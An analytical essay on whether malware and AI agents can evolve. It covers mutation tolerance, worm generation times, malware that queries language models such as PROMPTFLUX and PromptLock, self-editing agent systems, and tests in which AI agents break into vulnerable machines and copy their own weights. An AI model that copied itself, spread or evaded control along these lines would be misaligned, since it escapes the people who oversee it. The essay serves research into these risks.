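Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that ordinary machine code is too brittle for copying errors to give malware useful variation in behaviour. They wrote that x86, the instruction language of most Windows computers, tolerates only a fraction of a percent of random changes. For evolution to work well, they thought, 10 to 40 percent of changes should be neutral, neither helping nor harming the program.

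Neutral changes matter because a new ability may need several changes, and the lineage has to survive the early ones before they are of any use. Suppose that an ability needs three preparatory changes. If a quarter of all changes are neutral, the chance that three random changes in a row do no harm is

0.25³ = 1/64

If only 0.3 percent are neutral, the chance is

0.003³ ≈ 1/37,000,000

Iliopoulos and colleagues credit both of their percentages to Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*. But that paper tested a version of Redcode, not x86. Redcode is a language from a game in which programs fight each other in a simulated computer's memory. More than 99.7 percent of the changes to working parts of the Redcode programs were harmful. In 100 trials, each at least 2,000 generations long, no beneficial change appeared after the first 70 generations. The paper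 found that programs evolve better in languages that tolerate change, but it set no minimum of 10 percent.

Later measurements on real software showed a far higher tolerance for random edits. In *Software mutational robustness* (2013), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs, including the search tool grep and the compression tool bzip2, and reran each program's tests. On average, 36.8 percent of the edits left every test result unchanged, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

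Poor tests could explain this, since a program can be broken in ways its tests don't check. The researchers therefore included four small sorting programs with tests that exercised every instruction, and 26.7 percent of the edits to these were still neutral. They also examined 35 altered versions of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed.

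Random edits can be useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each without testing for the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed it.

In *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, Schulte (2014) concluded that x86 programs can be evolved, and cited Iliopoulos and colleagues as having said the opposite. For the four sorting programs, 35 percent of edits were neutral in assembly code, a readable version of machine code, but only 16 percent in finished program files. Instructions in a finished file refer to each other by position, so an edit that moves them can break the program.

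Even 16 percent is about 50 times the Redcode figure. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of change. Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole instructions already in the program, so each instruction was still valid. A copying error in the field may alter any bit of a file, including part of an instruction or an address. Tolerance for such errors is therefore probably lower than Schulte's figures.

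The researchers also used separate software to make the edits, test the results and keep the programs that worked. Malware in the field has to rely on accidents, and copying errors are rare because disks and networks detect most damaged data and repair or resend it. That rarity may limit malware's evolution as much as the brittleness of its code does.

### Accidents in the field

Some errors do leave a virus working, and Iliopoulos and colleagues collected several examples. One was the virus copy mentioned earlier, which got past most scanners and could still reproduce after random corruption of some inessential code. It was a copy of CIH, a 1998 virus that could erase a computer's disk and damage its firmware.

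This is a small case of real evolution. CIH copied its own code into each program it infected, so descendants of the damaged copy would normally have inherited the damage. They would have outlived undamaged copies wherever a scanner relied on the original bytes. Unlike a polymorphic virus's random key, the damage could spread through the population by selection. But it did not change what the virus did, and the advantage would have lasted only until antivirus companies updated their signatures.

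An error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted macro viruses, creating thousands of new variants. Macro viruses tolerated this damage unusually well. Many contained an instruction to continue after an error, so Word skipped the corrupted lines and ran the rest. A virus could lose much of its code and still spread, as long as the command that copied it to other documents was intact.

Copies of a damaged macro virus inherited the damage, because the virus copied whatever text it had. Some of the damage must also have affected behaviour, mainly by removing functions. For example, a virus that had lost the lines for deleting files would have spread without deleting anything. Iliopoulos and colleagues do not report how many of the thousands of variants spread widely or how long they lasted.

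Macro viruses could also mix when two of them infected the same document. The combined set of macros could include harmless ones that the document's owner had written. Spafford mentions an earlier case in which two strains of a Macintosh virus produced infections unlike either parent. Most of these hybrids were "sterile", meaning they could not reproduce.

The most successful combinations occurred when a virus infected a worm. Viruses such as Pinfi attach themselves to any suitable program, including worms. When the worm then sent itself to another computer, it took the virus with it. Security products did not always recognise the infected worm, which could help both spread. Sometimes an antivirus product created a new variant itself by removing the virus but leaving the worm's file slightly altered, and scanners then missed the worm.

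Here is how these cases do on the four tests:

| Case | Differs from its parent? | Do its copies inherit the change? | Does behaviour change? | Does survival change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIH | Yes | Very probably | No | Yes, until scanners are updated |
| Macro virus damaged by Word | Yes | Yes, if it can still copy itself | Sometimes, mostly by losing functions | Sometimes |
| Macintosh hybrid | Yes | Usually not, because most are sterile | Yes | Yes, mostly for the worse |
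| Worm carrying a virus | Yes | Yes, if the worm sends its own file | Yes | Yes, if scanners miss it |

Only the worm carrying a virus can gain a working ability and pass it on. But programmers had written both the worm and the virus, and the accident only brought them together. Biologists would compare this to two species that begin living together, or to a bacterium that picks up a gene from another, rather than to a mutation.

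Such combinations kept appearing. In January 2012 the Romanian antivirus company Bitdefender reported finding about 40,000 of them among 10 million malicious files, or 0.4 percent. This share doesn't give the rate at which new combinations arose, because a single infected worm that copied itself 40,000 times would produce the same count as 40,000 separate accidents. The other cases don't provide a rate either, because nobody recorded how many copies the viruses had made in total.

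Iliopoulos and colleagues also knew of a few attempts to write malware that would evolve by itself, such as the worm Zellome, but said these had failed. Since then, there seems to have been no confirmed case of malware developing a new ability through its own copying errors.

### Would 31,500 generations take weeks?

Iliopoulos and colleagues did not think a lack of time would prevent malware from evolving. The *E. coli* strain that gained the ability to feed on citrate took about 31,500 generations to do so, and they wrote that computer viruses could achieve a similar number "within weeks at most". Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation about every 58 seconds without a break.

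At least one worm has spread faster than that for a few minutes. When Slammer began to spread in January 2003, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Code Red infections doubled about every 37 minutes in July 2001. Both worms entered through flaws in server software.

A doubling time is not quite a generation time. If each copy makes new copies at a steady rate and nobody removes any, the generation time T is somewhat longer than the doubling time D:

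T = D / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 D

This gives the following results for the early part of each outbreak:

| Worm | Doubling time | Generation time | Time for 31,500 generations at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 4.5 days |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 3.2 years |

Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that computer viruses have generation times many orders of magnitude shorter than those of bacteria. Slammer's generation time was about a hundredth of the twenty minutes that *E. coli* needs to divide in rich broth, but Code Red's was more than twice as long as the bacterium's.

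Slammer's spread slowed because it ran out of machines to infect. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 in all. From then on, nearly all its attempts reached machines it had already infected or could not infect.

We can estimate how many generations fitted into the outbreak. Each new copy is one generation further from the original than its parent. If all existing copies are equally likely to be the parent, the second copy raises the average distance from the original by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. After N copies, the average is

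1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N − 0.42

For Slammer's 75,000 machines, this comes to about 11 generations. Code Red infected some 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, which gives about 12. The two worms spread at very different speeds but went through almost the same number of generations, because the number of machines set the limit. To average 31,500 generations this way, a worm would have to infect a number of machines more than 13,000 digits long.

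A worm can get past this limit only if it can reinfect machines, for example because their owners remove it without fixing the flaw. The number of copies may then level off, and if copies multiply and disappear at constant rates, the generation time will equal the average time a copy survives. A generation time of 58 seconds would require owners to clean each machine about a minute after infection, without fixing the flaw, and to keep doing this for three weeks. If they took ten days on average, 31,500 generations would take more than 860 years.

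Viruses that infect files have more targets, since one computer holds thousands of files, but they can also run out of files to infect. Spafford described how many viruses mark the files they infect and skip marked files, because repeated infections would make a file grow and reveal the virus.

The bacteria in the citrate experiment also stopped multiplying when they ran out of resources. They used up the sugar in their flasks each day and didn't divide again until the researchers moved one percent of them to fresh broth. The population then grew a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. At that daily rate, 31,500 generations take 13 years, even though a single division takes well under a day. Only one of the twelve populations kept this way had gained the ability to use citrate by then.

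Slammer would not have evolved even with more generations, because it sent out the same few hundred bytes each time. The Redcode programs varied but still did not adapt in 2,000 generations.

### Evolution in the laboratory

In *Evolvable Malware* (2009), Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues reported what they believed was the first experimental work on evolving computer viruses. They described 15 variants of Bagle, an email worm from 2004, by settings such as the wording of their emails and the date they stopped working. Their software then recombined and altered the settings over 500 generations, favouring combinations that resembled five of the known variants.

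Some of the results matched other real Bagle variants that the researchers had kept out of the selection process. The researchers also scanned a sample of the evolved files with two antivirus products. AVG's detected about 99 percent and Symantec's about 41 percent. The researchers did not run the undetected files, so some of those that Symantec's product missed may not have worked.

The experiment produced combinations of settings that the software had not been given as examples, but every setting came from a list of values that the Bagle family could use. Selection also favoured resemblance to known malware, whereas in the field a close resemblance usually makes a file easier to detect. The researchers' software produced each generation and the worms did not copy themselves, so the 500 generations don't correspond to any length of time in the field.

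Self-copying programs have evolved new abilities in Avida, a research system built for that purpose. Each program occupies one place on a grid and copies itself into neighbouring ones, with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations on numbers receive extra processor time, so they copy faster. In the tests by Ofria and colleagues, the grid held 3,600 programs. Each had a 5 percent chance of gaining or losing an instruction whenever it reproduced, in addition to other copying errors.

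Avida's designers also made its language tolerant of errors. In Redcode, as in x86, many instructions include numbers that specify where to find something, and a random change to the instruction or the number usually produces nonsense. Avida's instructions contain no such numbers, and a program instead locates places in its own code by searching for short patterns. It can therefore often still find the right place after an error inserts an extra instruction.

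To measure how well a program tolerates change, Ofria and colleagues tried every possible replacement of a single instruction. They calculated the fraction that did no harm:

f = N / ((D − 1)L)

Here N is the number of harmless or helpful replacements, D is the number of different instructions in the language, and L is the program's length. With Avida's standard 28 instructions, a program 200 instructions long has 27 × 200 = 5,400 possible replacements. The researchers wrote the first program by hand. Its f was only 0.005, which at that length would mean 27 harmless or helpful replacements out of 5,400, and its descendants evolved to tolerate more.

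So a language designed for evolution did not immediately make a hand-written program robust. Malware authors also write their programs by hand, and those programs have not been through thousands of generations of selection for surviving copying errors.

Small details of the language had large effects. With the standard instructions, most populations came to rely on a shortcut for calculating a program's length that worked only at its current length, which made it hard for programs to grow and acquire new abilities. When the researchers added a single instruction that reports a program's length, 96 of 100 populations used it and their programs could change length easily. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, later compared further designs in seven environments to find one that worked well in general.

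In a 2003 Avida experiment that Iliopoulos and colleagues cite, programs evolved a complex logical operation in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned extra processor time. When only the complex operation earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50. No one rewards malware in the field for the simpler steps. If a worm needs five changes to gain a new way into a computer, selection will spread the first four only if each helps the worm in some other way.

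## What changes when a language model rewrites the code?

A language model can make many changes to a program at once. If a worm needs five changes to gain an ability, a model might write all five together, so the first four would not have to help the worm by themselves. Since 2025, security researchers have found several malicious programs that query a language model while they run, including one meant to have the model rewrite the program itself. But Google and ESET, which found most of them, have not reported any that gained a new ability this way.

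### Engines and models

A polymorphic or metamorphic engine follows its author's rules, which are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. A language model rewrites a program using what it learned from a vast amount of human-written code, rather than a fixed list of transformations. The result will probably do the same job, but it may not.

Suppose a program sorts a list of names. A metamorphic engine might swap two instructions whose order doesn't affect the result. A language model might replace the whole sorting method. The new method could produce the same list, or it could put names that start with a lowercase letter after all those that start with a capital, so that "de Vries" moves from the Ds to the end, after "Zhang". The program's behaviour would then have changed, even though it would still run without an error.

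### PROMPTFLUX

Google's researchers found the malware PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, describes several versions that requested new code from Gemini, Google's language model. One version requested a rewrite of its entire source code every hour. Each rewrite was supposed to keep its Gemini access key and the instructions for requesting the next rewrite.

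PROMPTFLUX was designed to save the new version on the computer and copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. If this had worked, each copy would have inherited all earlier rewrites and started its own from there.

However, the researchers concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not yet break into a victim's device or network. In the samples they examined, its author had disabled the function that updated the program and limited the number of requests to Gemini. The researchers described no copy that had rewritten itself and then spread, so the hourly rate is what the author intended, not a measured rate.

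Even if malware successfully rewrote its code every hour, its generation time would still depend on how often it copied itself. A copy that stayed on one computer for ten days and then copied itself to a USB drive would have gone through 240 rewrites but only one generation.

A rewrite could also have affected how later rewrites were made, because the code that Gemini was supposed to rewrite included the request to Gemini. If one rewrite had dropped a sentence from the request, every later version in that lineage would have used the shorter request. The model stayed on Google's servers, so copies did not inherit it. PROMPTFLUX used the newest stable release of one Gemini model, so a new release could have changed how all copies were rewritten, whatever their ancestry.

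### PromptLock

The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. It had found Windows and Linux samples on VirusTotal but had not seen PromptLock in any attack. A week later, ESET added that academic researchers had contacted it about their study, whose prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET took this as support for its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It had listed seven samples with different hashes, so an apparent university experiment could have added seven files to a count of new malware.

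The study was by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*. Their prototype contains a fixed set of written requests, and each time it runs, a language model writes new code to carry them out. There is no rewriting interval, because the code is new in every run. The next run starts again from the same requests and not from the code that the last run produced:

```
PROMPTFLUX (as designed)    version 1 → version 2 → version 3 → ...

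PromptLock                  fixed requests → code for run 1
                            fixed requests → code for run 2
                            fixed requests → code for run 3
```

Changes can build up in the first arrangement but not in the second, where every variant comes directly from the same original, as when a server repacks one master program. The prototype also cannot spread to other computers, so it has no copies that could inherit changes.

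### Other malware that uses language models

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a Russian government-backed group using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware they had seen use a language model in a real operation. The malware sent fixed requests to a model for commands that would collect documents and information about the computer, and ran whatever came back. The researchers also saw newer samples in which the program itself had changed, but they attributed the changes to continued development, not to the model's answers.

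Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025. According to its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, the malware had Gemini write the code that downloads and runs other malware, but did not use the model to update itself. The researchers found small changes across many samples and thought that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. The developer therefore probably made the changes that lasted from one sample to the next.

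Attackers have also used models to write code before releasing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained a lot of model-written filler unrelated to their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Such filler is cryptic variation, much like the do-nothing instructions in the 1260 virus's decryptor.

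The same report describes PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe. PROMPTSPY can therefore behave differently from one phone to the next while its code stays the same.

### How often does model-written code work?

Raz and colleagues tested their prototype with two open models, which anyone can download and run, one with 20 billion weights and the other with 120 billion. They set up a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and did ten runs on each with different sets of files.

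The code for encrypting files worked in 85 percent of runs and the code for deleting them in 95 percent. The code for stealing files worked in 65 percent according to the paper's text, but apparently about 60 percent according to its table. When code failed, the model received an error report and tried again, so the success rate for first attempts was probably lower. No two pieces of code were identical, even when the request and the computer were the same.

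The researchers also checked whether the code followed the published description of the encryption method they had asked for. The larger model's code always did. The smaller model produced code that ran in eight cases, but only one followed the description. The other seven encrypted files differently because of small mistakes, such as putting bytes in the wrong order.

Those seven show functional variation in code that still runs, which random copying errors seldom produce. But the mistakes were not improvements, and in rare cases a mistake like this could make files impossible to recover, leaving a ransomware gang with nothing to offer in return for payment. Eight cases are also too few to give a reliable rate. And the models were writing code from a description, so these results don't measure how often a model would break an existing program by rewriting it.

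The prototype's behavior also depended on the computer it ran on. In all but one run, the model chose to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and delete them on the controller. This variation is a response to the surroundings, like an Arctic fox turning white in winter, rather than an inherited difference, because the same program would probably make the same choices again on similar computers.

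### Which changes are inherited?

Here are the four tests for each case:

| Case | Does it differ from the version before? | Do copies inherit the change? | Does behaviour change? | Does survival change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX with hourly rewriting | Yes, if rewriting works | Yes, if it saves and copies the rewrite | Possibly, through mistakes | Unknown |
| PromptLock's code | Yes, in every run | No | Sometimes, through mistakes | No copies to compare |
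| PROMPTSTEAL's commands | Probably | No | Probably very little | Unknown |
| Code that HONESTCUE requests | Probably | No | Probably very little | Unknown |
| Filler in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Yes, when developers add it | Only if developers keep it in later versions | No | Possibly |
| PROMPTSPY's actions | No, the program stays the same | No | Yes | Unknown |

Only PROMPTFLUX was designed to pass on a model's changes through its own copying, and its author had not finished it.

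### What limits the speed?

Malware that relies on a company's model needs continued access to it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX. Any copies that had already spread could have kept running, but they could not have rewritten themselves without another way to reach the model. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were struggling to build their own models and relied on commercial ones. Some attackers got access with stolen keys, which had a thriving black market.

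Cost is another limit. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's researchers, who call the price of model access and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Raz and colleagues estimated that a full run of their prototype would cost about $0.70 at one commercial model's prices. If 10,000 copies each did one full run an hour, they would cost $168,000 a day.

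An open model has no such fee, but someone still has to provide a computer that can run it. The smaller model in the study was about 14 gigabytes, while the Slammer worm was a few hundred bytes. Models may also refuse a request. The larger model often refused to write code that would read sensitive files, and that step succeeded in only 10 to 40 percent of its runs.

Broken rewrites would be a serious problem for a program that replaced itself every hour. If a share p of rewrites work, and one broken rewrite is enough to stop the program, the chance that it is still working after n rewrites is pⁿ:

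| Rewrites that work | Still working after a day (24 rewrites) | Still working after a week (168 rewrites) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2% | Practically none |
| 95% | 29% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 79% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 85% |

A success rate that sounds high for a single piece of code would therefore end most lineages within a day.

PROMPTFLUX also had no reported way to check whether a new version did better than the old one. Selection could still act if some copies survived and others didn't, but frequent rewriting would make it less effective. Suppose that one rewrite happens to add a useful feature, and that every later rewrite has a 1 percent chance of removing it. If the program copies itself after ten days, the chance that the feature is still there is

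0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09

With one rewrite a day, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Faster rewriting would produce more variation, but the copies would inherit less of what helped their parent. Biological viruses face a similar limit, because at very high mutation rates they lose useful genes faster than selection can preserve them.

### Faster repacking or a new kind of variation?

One interpretation is that language models give malware authors a faster way to repack. Google's more cautious statements come closest to this view. In February 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen experimental AI techniques lead to "revolutionary paradigm shifts". In May, the group listed PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE together with CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM as malware that used models for disguise.

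The other interpretation is that models are the first practical source of functional variation in malware, which Iliopoulos and colleagues had identified as the missing condition for evolution. Nobody at Google or ESET said exactly this, but some of their statements point in this direction. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that changed its behaviour while running as "a new operational phase of AI abuse", and thought that PROMPTFLUX's author wanted a program that could "evolve over time". ESET wrote that malware able to adapt to its surroundings and change tactics might be "a new frontier in cyberattacks". Raz and colleagues also stressed that their prototype's code and behaviour differed in every run.

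The first interpretation better fits the malware seen in real attacks. PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write commands for tasks that its developers had already chosen, and the filler in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM did nothing useful. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German summary of Google's September 2026 findings, mentions a Chinese group that uses models to disguise its code, which again changes the code's appearance.

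The seven faulty encryption programs give the second interpretation some support, because they show that a model can change what code does without stopping it from running. But to evolve this way, malware would also have to save its changes, keep working and spread, and some of the changes would have to help it.

Models may have a larger effect by helping people write malware faster. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that AI coding tools had sped up the development of polymorphic malware. Help Net Security describes an attack from the second quarter of 2026 in which AI agents, instructed by a person, took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords and other credentials. Google's researchers had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

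If authors can work this fast, new versions of a malware family could appear much more often than Conficker's did, but they would still come from the authors' source code.

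## Which changes in an AI agent are inherited, and how often do they occur?

If an AI agent copied itself, the copy would inherit whatever was in the files the agent copied, which could include its weights, scaffold and stored notes. The copy would not inherit a difference that the agent never saved, such as an unusual way of wording one email.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair:

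A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which in this definition includes the agent's memory. Each saved version is a starting point for later ones. In the agents studied, θ stays fixed and Σ is a folder of source code, so anyone can compare two versions line by line.

Where the model runs also affects what a copy inherits. An agent that runs an open model on its own machine can copy the weights, but one that relies on a company's model, as PROMPTFLUX did, doesn't have them.

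### Agent changes and their malware counterparts

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that sends a thousand emails may word each one differently. The wording of one email doesn't affect how the agent's copies will word theirs, just as a polymorphic virus's key doesn't affect the keys of its offspring. Account names aren't inherited either if every copy registers its own.

If an operator keeps the agents' standing instructions on a server and every copy downloads them each morning, the copies get their instructions from the server rather than from their parents. The instructions' family tree is therefore a star, as with server-side polymorphism. Unlike repacking, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, new instructions can change what the agents do.

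The counterpart of a new family version is a saved change to the agent's notes, instructions, tools or weights, or a move to a new base model. Malware authors make such changes in source code on their own computers. An agent could make them in the same files that it copies. Here is how the changes do on the four tests:

| Change in the agent | Malware counterpart | Does the copy differ? | Do its copies inherit the change? | Does behaviour change? | Does survival change? |
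|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded messages and random differences in output | Polymorphic code | Yes | No | Usually not in any way that matters | Sometimes, if a filter looks for certain words |
| New account name | Polymorphic code | Yes | No, if each copy registers its own | No | Sometimes, if defenders block names |
| File sent to all copies from one server | Server-side polymorphism | From older copies, but not from its siblings | No, each copy gets it from the server | Possibly | Possibly |
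| Saved edit to notes, instructions or tools | New family version | Yes | Yes, if the agent copies the file | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Changed weights or new base model | New family version | Yes | Yes, if the copy uses the same weights | Almost always | Unknown |

Notes vary most in their effects. A note that one customer prefers PDFs would make no difference to a copy working for someone else. But a note that a website blocks visitors who make more than ten requests a minute could help every descendant that uses the site.

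### When a new wording changes behaviour

The developer of a polymorphic engine knows which machine instructions can replace each other without changing what the program does. Nobody has a similar list of interchangeable wordings for language models, so a reworded instruction may look like cryptic variation and still alter behaviour.

Even changes in spacing can affect how well an agent performs. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested variants of an agent's instructions that differed only in spacing on 240 questions. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the variants ranged from one fewer correct answer to four more. With Phi-4-mini, they ranged from four fewer to ten more. Some of this variation was chance, but repeating a test on 180 questions with nothing changed altered only two results.

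Rewording had much larger effects in another of He's experiments. Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong. The original instructions were to keep its reasoning short and end with a line containing "Answer:" followed by the answer. The 27 usable revisions scored 19 percentage points lower on average than the original. Revisions that kept the instruction on length and format word for word lost about 5 points, and those that changed it lost 26.

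This comparison doesn't prove that the line caused the difference, because the model had decided whether to keep it. Many of the lost answers were in the wrong format or reached the length limit before giving an answer. When He allowed longer responses and accepted other formats, the average loss fell to about 10 points. The same change in behaviour was therefore more harmful under stricter marking.

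We can classify a reworded instruction by running the old and new versions several times on the same tasks. If the results differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the rewording is a functional change. If the agent has also saved the new wording in a file that it copies, the change is heritable.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented measurements of saved changes come from laboratory systems in which agents edit their own scaffolds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, which used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated these steps:

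1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model read the records of the parent's tests and proposed an improvement.
3. The parent edited a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The main run used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for agents to fix:

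| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New versions | 80 |
| Running time | About two weeks |
| Estimated cost | $22,000 |
| Versions that could still edit code | 51.3% |
| Score of the first agent | 20% |
| Score of the best agent | 50% |

In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

In the SWE-bench run, a new version appeared about every four hours and a working one about every eight, at an average cost of $275 per version. The system made two versions at a time, so no line of descent could have had more than about 40 generations. In the line that led to the best agent, two versions scored lower than their parents.

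Some of the edits gave the agents new abilities. The first agent could only replace whole files, but a later one could replace a chosen piece of text. Another edit made the agent check whether it had changed anything besides test files, and try again if it hadn't. Later versions inherited these edits because each began as a copy of its parent's code.

A reanalysis of the run's records found that 39 working versions scored an average of 1.1 percentage points higher than their parents, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six others. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 56 percent of the working versions outscored their parents, or 22 of the 80 attempts. The system tested each agent only once, so some of those 22 would have scored higher by chance.

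He also plotted the offspring's scores against their parents'. The slope, an estimate of heritability, was 0.65, compared with zero for a polymorphic virus's random keys. Chance differences between tests tend to flatten the slope, so the true heritability may be higher than 0.65.

### Selection did much of the work

We might expect a language model's edits to be better targeted than random mutations, because the model can read about a failure and try to fix it. One test of this used an idea from Luria and Delbrück's experiment on bacteria, which tested whether mutations arise in response to the threat they protect against. The Darwin Gödel Machine often picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random and showed it to the model that proposed improvements. If the edits were well targeted, they should have fixed that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

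The edits did not fix the chosen task more often than expected by chance. Of 145 edits from six runs, 12 fixed it, and He calculated that about 16 would have done so if the choice had made no difference. The edits might still have been useful, since the system had asked for general improvements. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, where the model saw the correct answer, 14 of the 27 revisions fixed the question the model had seen, when fewer than eight would have been expected by chance. However, these revisions also lowered the overall score by 19 points.

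He then simulated the main run with edits that were as likely to do harm as good. Selection alone raised the best score to 51 percent in a typical simulation, almost exactly the real system's score. This shows that the edits need not have been improvements on average, though it does not rule out other explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without an archive, in which every working agent replaced its parent even if it scored lower. After 80 attempts, the best score rose only from 20 to 23 percent. Heritable changes in behaviour kept occurring, but nothing favoured those that raised the score.

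Selection was also expensive, because testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Agents that spread on their own would have no laboratory to test them, and their survival might depend more on avoiding removal than on writing good code. The eight-hour interval between working versions therefore shows how fast agents can change under favourable conditions, but not how fast they would adapt in the field.

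### Systems that can change more of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the procedure that proposed improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the agent's own code. The new system's gains on Polyglot were similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents also added features that helped with later edits, such as a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

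Agents that had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at producing agents for a new task, marking solutions to olympiad maths problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the inherited procedure for making improvements, rather than from the code for solving tasks. An inherited change can thus affect how useful later changes are. But the underlying models and the tests stayed fixed, and the researchers did not claim to show that improvement would keep speeding up.

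*SIA* (2026) describes a system that can update both a model's weights and its scaffold. In other systems, an agent's weights change only when someone supplies a different model.

New versions of open models come out every few months. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. By May 2026 researchers were experimenting with Qwen 3.6, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. An agent could change models more often by switching between developers. The developers set the pace of releases, which doesn't depend on how often the agent copies itself.

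A new model can also change the value of the scaffold that an agent has inherited. Zhang and colleagues tried the first and best scaffolds from their two runs with other models:

| Scaffolds from | Tested with | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
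| Polyglot run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The researchers concluded that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point are weak evidence. A tool that helps an agent running on one model may do almost nothing for a descendant running on another.

### Can agents copy themselves yet?

Agents have copied themselves in tests, but there seems to be no documented case of a lasting lineage outside them as of December 2026.

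The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test the skills an agent would need to copy itself. The agent has to obtain money, computing power and a model's weights, then set up a copy on another machine and keep it running. One group of tasks tests whether the copy can make a further copy. This group is the most relevant to generation time, because an agent whose copies can't reproduce has only one generation of offspring.

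In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 task groups. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and AISI had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

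In more recent experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and started working copies of themselves, which then did the same on other machines. The Decoder reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the successful agents copied both the weights and the software around them.

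This was true only of agents based on open models. Claude and GPT agents could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The new agent ran on a different model from its parent, and any traits specific to the parent's weights were lost in the first generation.

Palisade also simulated what would happen if agents could keep spreading at the rate seen in the tests and never ran out of targets. Agents based on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If they multiplied at a constant rate, their generation time would have been

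12 hours / ln 13,000 ≈ 76 minutes

The average copy would have been only about nine generations from the original, by the formula we used for Slammer. Palisade called the simulation an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which machines to attack.

The size of each copy is another obstacle. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, told the Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. At 100 megabits a second, each transfer would take more than two hours. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with a model running on the attacked machines outside a test. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, which suggests that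 it had not arrived yet.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured how often agents in the field pass on useful changes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an agent copies itself once a day, that one copy in ten carries a new saved change, and that one such change in ten alters behaviour. The chance that a given copy carries a new heritable change in behaviour is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If we follow one line from parent to copy, the average interval between such changes is

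1 day / (0.1 × 0.1) = 100 days

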